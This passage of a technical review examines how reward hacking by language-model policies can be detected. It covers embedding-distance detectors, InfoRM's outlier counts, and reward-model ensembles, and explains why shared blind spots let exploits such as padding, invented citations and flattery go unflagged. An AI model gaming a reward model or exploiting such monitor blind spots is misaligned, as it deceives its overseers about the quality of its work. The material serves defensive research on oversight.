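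DDU is designed to use the classifier's entropy to detect ambiguous images and density only to detect unfamiliar ones, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. The result still matters for anyone monitoring a reward model, who needs to find misjudged outputs, not just unfamiliar ones.

Postels and colleagues also varied how strongly training enforced the distance condition. They found no strong relationship between enforcement and the scores, which should have improved if these methods work because they preserve distances. They suspect this is because the condition uses pixel distance. In a test on rotated handwritten digits, stronger enforcement clearly improved only the method that trained the network to reconstruct its input from its features.

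In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) found that adding a reconstruction loss did not prevent feature collapse. The loss gave small gains on handwritten digits but none on the more varied images of CIFAR-100, and some features still collapsed completely in toy examples. One likely reason is that the network only has to reconstruct reference data. If something never varies in that data, the decoder can reproduce it without information from the embedding.

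The two-sided condition reduced collapse in Charpentier and colleagues' experiments, mostly because of the residual connections. It improved detection on digits and CIFAR-10 but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or medical images of tissue. It also made classifiers less accurate on shifted data. For example, a network trained on ordinary digits and forced to keep color information did worse on colored digits.

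Generalizing to new kinds of input conflicts with detecting them. A classifier that ignores color can classify a red 7 correctly, but its embedding can't be used to detect that the color is new. The better a network generalizes, the less its embedding may reveal about what changed. A separate network for detection would avoid this conflict but would require running a second model.

Better training data helped more than the constraints did. When Charpentier and colleagues pretrained the network on ImageNet instead of only on CIFAR-100, the detection scores of two methods rose from 77 to 89 and from 82 to 90 out of 100. Learning to recognize many kinds of object encourages a network to retain more distinctions.

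### Whether these detectors measure the right thing

Li and colleagues treat the result with dogs as one case of a general mistake. In the extended version of their paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, they argue that distance measures only whether an input has unusual features. Someone using the detector wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. The answers to these two questions can differ because the network learned its features for another purpose.

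To measure how much this matters, Li and colleagues tested four image classifiers trained on ImageNet against three unfamiliar datasets: ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside the classifiers' 1,000 categories; a set of textures; and iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. For each pair of classifier and dataset, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Real detectors do not have the unfamiliar examples. Even the oracle could not fully separate the harder datasets from the familiar images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible because some familiar and unfamiliar images have indistinguishable features.

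The oracle's error is an estimate of the overlap rather than a strict limit, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. If unfamiliar embeddings surrounded the familiar ones, the oracle would miss many of them, while Mahalanobis distance would detect them easily. But when the oracle fails on embeddings from a network that never had to learn the relevant difference, overlap is the most likely explanation.

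Even when the features contain the difference, the score may give it too little weight. Suppose an embedding has 768 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar inputs are shifted by 4 standard deviations in one of them. The squared distance of a familiar input averages 768, with a standard deviation of 39. The shift adds only 16, which gives an AUROC of about 0.61. If the embedding had only 32 features, including the shifted one, the AUROC would be about 0.88.

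Li and colleagues found a similar effect in real embeddings. They identified the main directions of variation in the familiar and unfamiliar images together, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. Using only these directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

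Choosing the directions requires the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one dataset does not carry over to another. With one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant that subtracts the distance to the overall mean of the reference data, did not solve this either.

Fitting the reference data better doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance of one network's embeddings with the identity matrix, which gives every direction the same weight. As they did so, the Gaussian fit the familiar images less accurately but became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. The best weighting depends on the network, however. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found a vision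 transformer whose most useful directions were mainly those with low variance, to which Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight.

### Their argument about uncertainty scores

Many detectors use a classifier's uncertainty instead of distances between embeddings. For example, they flag an image if the highest probability the classifier gives any class is low. Li and colleagues object that this measures uncertainty about which label is correct, not whether any label applies. A familiar photograph has an uncertain label if it shows both a cat and a dog. The classifier they trained on cars and trucks often labeled dogs as trucks with high confidence, though neither label was correct.

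Both kinds of error appeared in larger networks. Uncertainty scores distinguished ImageNet photographs that fit several labels from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores did about as well as guessing on striped textures, because the classifiers were often confident about those images. Across 14 networks and the three unfamiliar datasets, the highest-probability score missed 66.5% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that passed 95% of familiar ones.

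They found the same problem in text. The language model BART had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Uncertainty scores missed 95% to 96% of examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, which is no better than flagging 5% of all examples at random. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model could still have judged many of these examples correctly. The scores therefore failed to detect novelty, but not necessarily errors. Postels and colleagues' results also suggest that these are different tasks, since ordinary entropy found wrong predictions better than DDU did.

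More data does not solve the problem. A Bayesian model's uncertainty about its parameters shrinks as training data accumulate, but unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. When Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian final layer to recognize airplanes, dogs and trucks, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training data grew.

The most direct remedy is to add a class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

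### The case for feature-distance scores

The best reply is that a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks is an unusually bad starting point. Modern detectors use networks trained on far more varied data, and their features often contain the relevant differences. With the largest network Li and colleagues tested, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was only slightly above 5%. They agree that broad pretraining generally helps, but found that the oracle's error falls slowly as networks grow. Most of the remaining error came from the difficulty of choosing which feature directions to use, and better scores might reduce it.

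Janiak and colleagues show that developers can improve the score without any unfamiliar examples. They divide each embedding by its length raised to a power β. Setting β to 0 leaves the embedding unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives Müller and Hein's normalization. They choose β to minimize the product of two properties of the familiar embeddings, the local intrinsic dimension and how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. Across many networks, detection tended to be better when this product was low, and choosing β this way usually worked better than fixing it at 0 or 1. With one large vision transformer, the resulting detector missed 25% of unfamiliar images on average over five datasets, compared with 45% for the highest-probability score.

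Some reported failures come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, although memos were in both the network's training data and the detector's reference data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911 and plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.937.

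These replies show that feature distance can work well, but they do not guarantee that it will work with a given network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that the match between network and detector alone explained more than 20% of the variation in detection performance, and that training methods that raised accuracy sometimes harmed detection. Using a larger network does not solve this problem either. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is a benchmark of unfamiliar images found within ImageNet's validation set. The best detector built on a supervised classifier missed 64.4% of them, even with features from the 7-billion-parameter model DINOv3.

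Balachandran's corrected tests also support part of Li and colleagues' argument. In one test, a language model learned to sort posts from online discussion groups by topic, without seeing any from a group on Macintosh hardware. Detectors that used only familiar posts scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on posts from that group. A linear classifier trained on both familiar and Macintosh posts reached 0.882, using measurements of how the model's embeddings changed when parts of the model were switched off. This suggests that the model contained much of the information needed to separate the two kinds of post, but that the detectors could not extract it without examples of the unfamiliar kind.

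Developers can run a similar comparison on known exploits. If a classifier trained on labeled embeddings cannot separate the exploits from good answers, a distance score on the same embeddings probably won't either, and they need a different network or layer. If the classifier succeeds where the distance score fails, they can give the directions it uses more weight in the distance score. They should then test the new score on exploits that weren't used to choose the weights, because weights that help detect one kind of exploit may make another kind harder to detect.

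## Looking for unfamiliar outputs in a reward model's embeddings

A reward model's embeddings are a convenient place to look for unfamiliar outputs, because the model computes them whenever it scores a response and everything that influences the score passes through them. But training a classifier can erase differences between inputs that aren't needed to predict the labels, and a reward model may need to keep even fewer differences, because it only has to rank responses by a single number.

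### Why ranking might erase more than classifying

Suppose the output layer is linear, so the reward is w · h, where h is the embedding and w is a list of weights. Moving h at right angles to w does not change the reward, so in an embedding of 4,096 numbers, 4,095 independent directions have no effect on it. By comparison, a linear classifier with 1,000 classes can use up to 999 directions. If raters never noticed whether citations were real, the training loss would be the same whether or not the embedding recorded whether they were real.

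When raters disagree, distinguishing two responses may not reduce a reward model's training loss, even if the raters care about the difference. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) discuss a case in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* where two-thirds of raters prefer response A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A reward model minimizes its loss by giving all three responses the same score, but that loss is still 0.057 nats per comparison higher than if it predicted the raters' actual probabilities. An embedding that merges A and C allows the same loss, so keeping them apart doesn't improve training loss.

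Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One comes from preference information that the embedding discards, and the other from forcing the remaining preferences into a single score. A richer embedding reduces the first part but can increase the second. In tests on three preference datasets, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. The tests used pretrained sentence encoders, so they show when discarding features could reduce the loss, but not whether trained reward models discard them.

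There are also reasons to expect a reward model's embeddings to collapse less than a classifier's. A classifier can map every cat to the same point, but a reward model has to place responses on a continuous scale. It also has to recognize errors, refusals and rambling in answers to thousands of different prompts, so its earlier layers must compute many features even if the last layer needs only one.

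### What pretraining may preserve

Reward models usually start as language models, which need detailed features to predict text. Preference training may be too short to erase these features. For example, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) made only one pass through their preference data in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*.

Some features that predict preferences exist before preference training begins. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong reward models built by adding only a linear output layer to a frozen vision-language model. Preference training cannot erase features from a frozen network, but most developers update the whole network. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) warns that this can distort the pretrained features because the new output layer starts with random weights.

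The paper's remedy is to keep the original output layer, which predicts words, beside the new one. Training then minimizes

(1 − α) · reward loss + α · text-generation loss,

so the shared embedding has to remain useful for writing text. The aim was to rank unfamiliar responses better. The method might also help a novelty detector by preserving differences that preference labels ignore, but a developer would have to test this separately.

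*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) relies on the embeddings retaining signs of exploitation. It trains a small "auditor" network on the outputs of a policy that searches for exploits. The auditor uses the activations just before the reward model's output layer to estimate whether a response is genuine or exploitative. It can therefore use directions that a distance score would give little weight, but it may not recognize exploits unlike those in its training data.

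### Compressing the embedding on purpose

The most detailed work on finding exploits in a reward model's embeddings makes the model discard information deliberately. Miao and colleagues call their reward model InfoRM and base it on the information bottleneck, a method for learning compact representations. The objective is to maximize

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y),

where X is the text of the two responses with their prompt, S is the compressed embedding, and Y records which response people preferred. I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The first term favors information that predicts the preference, while the second penalizes anything else the embedding retains about the text.

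These quantities are hard to calculate, so training optimizes a bound instead. For each response, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of 128 or 256 features. It draws a random value for each feature from the corresponding Gaussian, and a small final network turns the values into a reward. The loss is the usual preference loss plus β times a penalty for each response, which adds up

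½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

over the features. This is the KL divergence between the feature's Gaussian and a standard Gaussian.

A feature has no penalty if its mean is always 0 and its standard deviation always 1, but then it is pure noise and contains no information about the response. If its mean is instead 1 for the preferred response and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 0.82 per response. This adds 0.16 to the loss for the pair if β is 0.1. In the example about South Africa's president, widening the gap between the scores from 1 to 2 lowered the preference loss by 0.18, from 0.31 to 0.13, so a feature that did this would be only just worth keeping.

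The compression reduced accuracy little, if at all. With Llama2-7B as the base model, InfoRM picked the preferred response in 73.7% of new pairs from the helpfulness dataset used in training, compared with 73.6% for a standard reward model. On RewardBench, a collection of less familiar pairs, it scored 68.7% against 64.9%. A few hundred features are evidently enough to predict these preferences. A standard reward model could therefore discard a lot of information without increasing its loss, but these results don't show that it does so.

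### Counting outliers during training

To look for exploits, Miao and colleagues pass responses from the SFT model through InfoRM and calculate the mean and covariance of the compressed embeddings. They measure the squared Mahalanobis distance of each of the policy's responses from that mean. If the SFT embeddings are Gaussian, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. With 128 features, the average is 128 and 1% of SFT responses exceed about 168. They count any response beyond the 1% cutoff as an outlier.

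The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of outliers in a batch. It should be about 1% for a policy that still writes like the SFT model. A batch of 1,000 responses would then have about 10 outliers, with a standard deviation of about 3, so a rise to 3% would be clear.

The experiments covered four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and prompts from fifteen datasets, including everyday instructions, factual questions and requests for harmful advice. With every model and dataset, the responses that GPT-4 labeled as exploits lay far from the SFT responses, while the policy's other responses stayed close to them. When policies trained against a standard reward model, MOP started low and rose sharply as the outliers appeared, but it stayed low throughout training against InfoRM.

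Miao, Zhang and colleagues found a similar jump with a different measure in an earlier version of the work, *InfoRM* (2024). They grouped the policy's responses into clusters, measured the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest SFT response, and summed the distances, weighted by cluster size. With a standard reward model and helpfulness prompts, this measure jumped between steps 600 and 700 of training.

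Some of these tests used InfoRM only to monitor training, while a standard reward model supplied the training signal. This makes the detector somewhat independent, because the policy is exploiting another network's errors. In GPT-4's comparisons for Llama2-7B on two datasets, stopping training when MOP rose produced better policies than training against the standard model with a KL penalty.

The method did not work on a standard reward model's embeddings, which were more scattered. Miao and colleagues found that outliers among them did not reliably correspond to exploits, and the 2024 version also reported only weak correlations for these embeddings. A developer therefore cannot assume that an outlier count from an existing reward model can be interpreted in the same way as MOP. The choice of distance also mattered. On InfoRM's embeddings, Mahalanobis distance separated the exploits clearly,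 but Euclidean distances overlapped heavily and cosine distances were close to zero for all kinds of response.

### Turning the distance into a penalty

The same distance can replace the KL penalty during reinforcement learning. The policy then maximizes

r(x) − γ · d(x),

where r(x) is InfoRM's reward for a response, d(x) is its Mahalanobis distance from the SFT responses, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the KL penalty, this doesn't directly discourage new wording. A response can use words that the SFT model would rarely choose, as long as its compressed embedding stays near the others.

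Miao and colleagues trained policies against InfoRM with different penalties, then asked GPT-4 to compare their responses. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentages of comparisons that the policy with the distance penalty won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Language model | Against no penalty, helpfulness | Against no penalty, harmlessness | Against KL penalty, helpfulness | Against KL penalty, harmlessness |
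|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |

The distance penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where policies trained against InfoRM without a penalty still showed some exploitation. It added little on helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM had already removed the visible exploits. It still did much better than the KL penalty on those prompts, which suggests that the KL penalty was limiting useful changes. The policies were trained for a single pass through the prompts, so these results are weak evidence about whether the distance penalty would still work under longer optimization against it.

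Miao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the penalty. If the reward is linear in the embedding and the true weights lie within a known distance of the fitted ones, the lowest possible reward is the fitted reward minus a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance. Training with the penalty is then a form of pessimism, in which the policy gets only the reward that the data can support.

This derivation assumes that the responses in the preference data are independent samples from the SFT model's distribution. But in the main experiments, the SFT models were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, while the preference pairs came from separate Anthropic datasets. The two responses in a pair also answer the same prompt, so they are not independent.

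The fact that both responses in a preference pair share a prompt can matter in practice. Suppose a fifth of the prompts are in Spanish and every response is in the language of its prompt. Spanish answers are then common in the reference data, so a Spanish answer to an English question may receive only a small penalty. But no preference pair contains both a Spanish and an English answer, so the preference data doesn't test how the reward model ranks one against the other.

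### Why compression could help

Discarding information can make exploits easier to detect, even though it is the suspected cause of collapse. Miao and colleagues explain that the bottleneck removes details irrelevant to preferences, leaving a compact embedding in which exploits stand out. This fits the earlier calculation, in which Mahalanobis distance detected a shift in one feature more easily when the embedding had fewer irrelevant features.

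On this explanation, distance fails in a standard reward model because its embeddings contain too much irrelevant variation. The scatter that Miao and colleagues observed fits this explanation better than it fits severe collapse, which would leave little variation. But scattered embeddings can still omit a particular difference. For example, they might vary widely with topic and tone without recording whether a citation is real.

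Training also favors retaining signs of the exploits in these tests, which were mostly repetitive, evasive or off-topic responses. People usually dislike such responses, so these faults probably affected many preference labels. If raters never checked citations, invented ones would not have affected the labels, and training would have favored discarding the difference between real and invented citations. InfoRM could therefore be good at detecting faults that raters noticed but bad at detecting those they missed. Its success in these tests is compatible with feature collapse, because the two may concern different features.

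Some responses may also be outliers only because InfoRM scores them very differently from ordinary responses. If the reward is linear in the embedding, a response's Mahalanobis distance is at least the number of standard deviations between its reward and the SFT average. With 128 features, a response more than 13 standard deviations below the average would be an outlier for this reason alone. A developer should therefore check whether the distance detects exploits that InfoRM's reward does not, especially when another reward model is training the policy.

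### What the evidence leaves out

The exploit labels may make InfoRM's detector look better than it is. Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4 three criteria for labeling exploits: severe repetition, excessive caution, and straying from the question. One of their examples answers a question about soil for cacti, then wishes the user luck and explains how to move a succulent outdoors. These are real failures, but many should be detectable without an embedding. Response length, a repetition count and a list of common refusals would make a useful baseline.

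GPT-4 was not told to look for invented citations, confident errors or flattery, so it would usually have labeled a response with one of these faults as normal. If that response lay close to the SFT responses, it would even have seemed to confirm that normal responses lie close to them. Suppose a policy produces 70 repetitive exploits that the detector catches and 30 invented citations that it misses. The detector's recall would be 100% according to these labels, but its true recall would be 70%.

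The evidence for InfoRM as a reward model is somewhat broader. In simulations for the 2024 version, a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judgment. With a standard 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the scores given by the larger model eventually fell as KL divergence grew, but with InfoRM they kept rising, even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. This supports the claim that compression reduces overoptimization, but it does not test whether individual outliers are exploits.

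Miao and colleagues show the separation mainly in plots, so readers cannot tell how many acceptable responses a developer would have to review. *IR³* (2026), which tries to reconstruct the reward behind a policy's behavior, reports detection results that are easier to compare. Its detector has AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91 across several kinds of exploitation, while the original reward and simple heuristics score between 0.58 and 0.79. The paper also uses InfoRM as a baseline for preventing exploits, and criticizes such methods for acting on the whole reward without identifying the features responsible.

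Two processing steps make MOP harder to interpret. The first is a filter that keeps only embeddings within a region containing most of the distribution, so that the data better fit the Gaussian assumption. If the filter removes 5% of the SFT responses, and all of these lie beyond the outlier cutoff, an unchanged policy would have a MOP of about 6% instead of 1%. Developers can avoid this error by measuring MOP on held-out SFT responses and using that figure as the baseline.

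The second step remaps the embeddings while preserving local structure, which Miao and colleagues say makes exploits easier to distinguish. The reported performance is for the whole procedure, so plain Mahalanobis distance on InfoRM's embeddings may work less well.

### Measuring distance from the preference data

MOP measures how far a policy has moved from the SFT model, whereas Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, measured how far a policy had moved from the data the reward model learned from. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter policy directly on preference pairs, using three strengths of a setting that keeps the policy close to its starting point. They then trained each resulting policy against the average score of three smaller reward models, on school math problems with known answers. They measured novelty as the cosine distance between a response's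 embedding in one of the reward models and the average embedding of that model's preference data.

The version with the strongest setting wrote responses closest to the preference data but had the most reward hacking, with a cumulative hacking score of 145.8, compared with 43.0 and 31.1 for the other two. If the result holds up, a policy can exploit a reward model while its outputs stay close to the preference data in that model's embeddings. One would expect this if the embeddings did not record the relevant differences.

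But the evidence is weak. There were only three conditions, and the novelty score used cosine distance, which failed to separate exploits in Miao and colleagues' comparison. The hacking score adds up the gap between the reward and true accuracy, each relative to its starting value, but counts only the periods when the reward was ahead, and it was behind most of the time. In the condition with the lowest hacking score, the gap reached −3 million, probably because Sahoo and colleagues divided by a starting reward close to zero.

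### Separating features instead of discarding them

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* also draws on the information bottleneck, for a method meant to remove biases such as a preference for long answers. But if the method removes information about length from the embedding, a detector that uses the same embedding may fail to detect that the policy's answers are getting longer.

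One way around this is to keep such features but prevent them from affecting the reward. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with CausalRM, which splits the embedding into two sets of features and computes the reward from only the first. A second output layer is trained to predict preferences from the other set, and the encoder is trained to make this impossible, so that the second set contains only features such as length and style. A decoder must also reconstruct the original embedding from both sets, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.

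Wang and colleagues see this split as a source of diagnostic signals. A detector could monitor the two sets separately and distinguish a change in style from a change in the features that determine the reward. But the decoder only has to reconstruct the reward model's embedding, not the response. CausalRM trains the underlying language model at the same time, so if that model stops encoding whether a citation is real, the decoder can still reconstruct its embedding perfectly.

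The claim that reward models collapse more severely than classifiers is therefore still a hypothesis, but developers can test it on their own model. They could collect pairs of answers that differ only in whether a citation is real, then train the same kind of simple classifier separately on embeddings from the SFT model and from the reward model built on it. If the classifier succeeds with the SFT model's embeddings but fails with the reward model's, preference training has probably removed the difference or made it harder to extract. The detector should then use the SFT model's embeddings, or those from an earlier layer of the reward model where the classifier still succeeds.

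## Scoring by disagreement between reward models

Disagreement scores compare several reward models with one another, whereas likelihood and feature-distance scores compare an output with reference data. Developers train an ensemble of reward models on the same preferences and use the spread of their scores for an output as its novelty score. The training data should push the models toward agreement on familiar outputs, but their scores for unfamiliar ones depend more on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights. If every model overrates an exploit by the same amount, that shared error does not increase the spread.

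### Five scores for each response

The reward models' scores need a common scale before their spread can measure disagreement. Because the Bradley–Terry loss fixes only the differences between scores, one model may score every answer to a prompt 3 points higher than another. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solved this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which keeps scores centered near zero.

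In the invented example below, five reward models score three responses on such a scale. People would judge only the thorough answer to be good.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token repeated for a page | 2.6, −0.8, 0.1, −1.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | −1.2 | −0.67 | 1.32 |
| Thorough answer | 1.1, 0.9, 1.3, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.14 |
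| Answer padded with confident filler | 1.7, 1.9, 1.8, 2.0, 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.79 | 0.14 |

A policy trained against the first model alone would learn to repeat the token. The ensemble prevents this because its mean score for the repeated token is low and the spread is large enough to flag. But the padded answer has the same spread as the thorough one and a higher mean, so no threshold on the spread can separate them.

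The "lowest" and "mean minus half the variance" columns show two ways of building disagreement into the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both, along with the plain mean, from one formula:

effective reward = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. A very large β gives the mean, a β near zero gives the lowest score, and in between the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Every version ranks the padded answer first, because the five scores contain no sign that anything is wrong with it.

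### Early experiments with one base model

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model on human comparisons of summaries, giving each copy a new output layer and a random half of the data. Requesting labels for the comparisons where the copies disagreed most worked no better than choosing comparisons at random. They then replaced the human raters with a model whose preference probabilities they knew, so they could measure each prediction's error exactly. Disagreement was only weakly correlated with error, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model.

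Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had more success using ensembles to train policies. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment and labeled the preference data. Most ensembles had five 44-million-parameter members, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

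With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, optimizing the lowest score from several reward models or their variance-penalized mean produced no overoptimization. Quality was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Optimizing the plain mean still caused overoptimization when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two conservative scores reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered quality.

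Disagreement also rose as the policy moved away from its starting point, as a novelty score should. With noisy labels, the variance among the reward models' scores grew about 2.5 times while the policy trained on the mean score. But the variance also started much higher than with clean labels, so high variance can reflect noisy labels rather than novelty.

The simulated raters made mistakes at random, whereas real raters who never check citations make the same mistake every time, and every ensemble member can learn it. The experiment therefore tested ensembles mainly against errors that vary with the training run, which ensembles handle best.

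### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each version was trained on. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. These were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. For example, the 3-billion-parameter models for summaries of Reddit posts had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

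The differences appeared once a reward model was used to select outputs. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.88 on average. Models with the same pretraining scored those summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning would therefore reveal less than half of the gap that an ensemble with different pretraining would.

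More varied ensembles also selected better outputs. A larger reward model scored the selected summaries above the SFT model's in 90.0% of cases when the ensemble's members had different pretraining, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% when a single reward model made the selection. The larger model was trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking after reinforcement learning when they used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences, as the judge.

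They also found exploits that even the most varied ensembles rewarded:

- Lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the dialogue data, but about half of the outputs after training against the ensemble. The same happened with three of its five members individually.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which reduces the risk of stating anything false.

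Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Suppose preferred summaries are slightly longer than rejected ones, and an ensemble's five reward models learn to add 0.100, 0.105, 0.110, 0.115 and 0.120 points for every ten extra words. A summary with 200 unnecessary words then gains between 2.0 and 2.4 points from each model, an average error of 2.2 points with a standard deviation of only 0.14. Disagreement can therefore fail to detect large distribution shifts as well as small ones.

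### Why members make the same mistakes

Shared preference data teach every member the same blind spots. A shared base model adds others, and here the problem closely resembles feature collapse. If two members are linear output layers on the same embedding z, with weights w₁ and w₂, their scores differ by

(w₁ − w₂) · z.

If z is the same for a real citation and an invented one, the ensemble's disagreement is the same for both, however many output layers it has.

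A Bayesian linear output layer estimates the uncertainty in one set of weights instead of training several sets. For a response with embedding z, the uncertainty in the reward is √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H measures how much the embeddings of preferred and rejected responses differ in each direction. This has the same form as Mahalanobis distance, so it also misses differences that the embedding omits.

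Ensemble members whose whole network is fine-tuned can develop different embeddings, even though they start from the same features. Using different base models adds more diversity. The 2026 paper *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared ten leading reward models and found consistent differences between the values favored by those built on Llama and those built on Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. Disagreement within an ensemble that mixes base models could expose these biases, but not biases that the base models share or that come from the preference data.

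Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error mathematically. Let each of J members have an error c + u, where c is common to all of them and u is independent for each. Then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u),

where disagreement is the variance among the members' scores. The common error does not appear in the second formula. With five members and Var(u) at 0.5, disagreement averages 0.4 whether Var(c) is 0 or 0.5. But the variance of the mean's error is 0.1 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions about extreme errors, the best-scoring of 64 responses could be overrated by up to 0.9 points on average in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

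They also prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal the common error. If all five members overrate padded answers by 1.5 points, they give the same scores that accurate members would give if padded answers were 1.5 points better. Finding the error requires outside evidence of the answers' quality.

### How many independent opinions an ensemble contains

If the members' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging J members reduces the error as much as averaging

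J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7. In Afrin and Shihab's tests on real reward models, ensembles of four were worth about 1.5.

Language models prompted to act as judges also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of the questions were ambiguous, which could explain some of the shared errors, but the nine were equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses.

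Choosing models from different companies barely helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a better result for another panel, whose ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones. Their correlation fell from 0.21 to 0.11 after an adjustment for question difficulty, so roughly half of it came from some questions being hard for every judge.

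*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when their architectures and providers differed. If this holds for reward models, disagreement between them will detect a smaller share of their errors as they improve.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school math problems, using the average judgment of four models from different families as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

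### Cheaper estimates and attempts to make members differ

Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to get a spread of scores from one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three linear output layers on a single network and got results similar to using three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025), however, cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added throughout a network, protected better against reward hacking than linear output layers did. Adapters can change the embedding, so the members of an adapter ensemble can differ in more ways.

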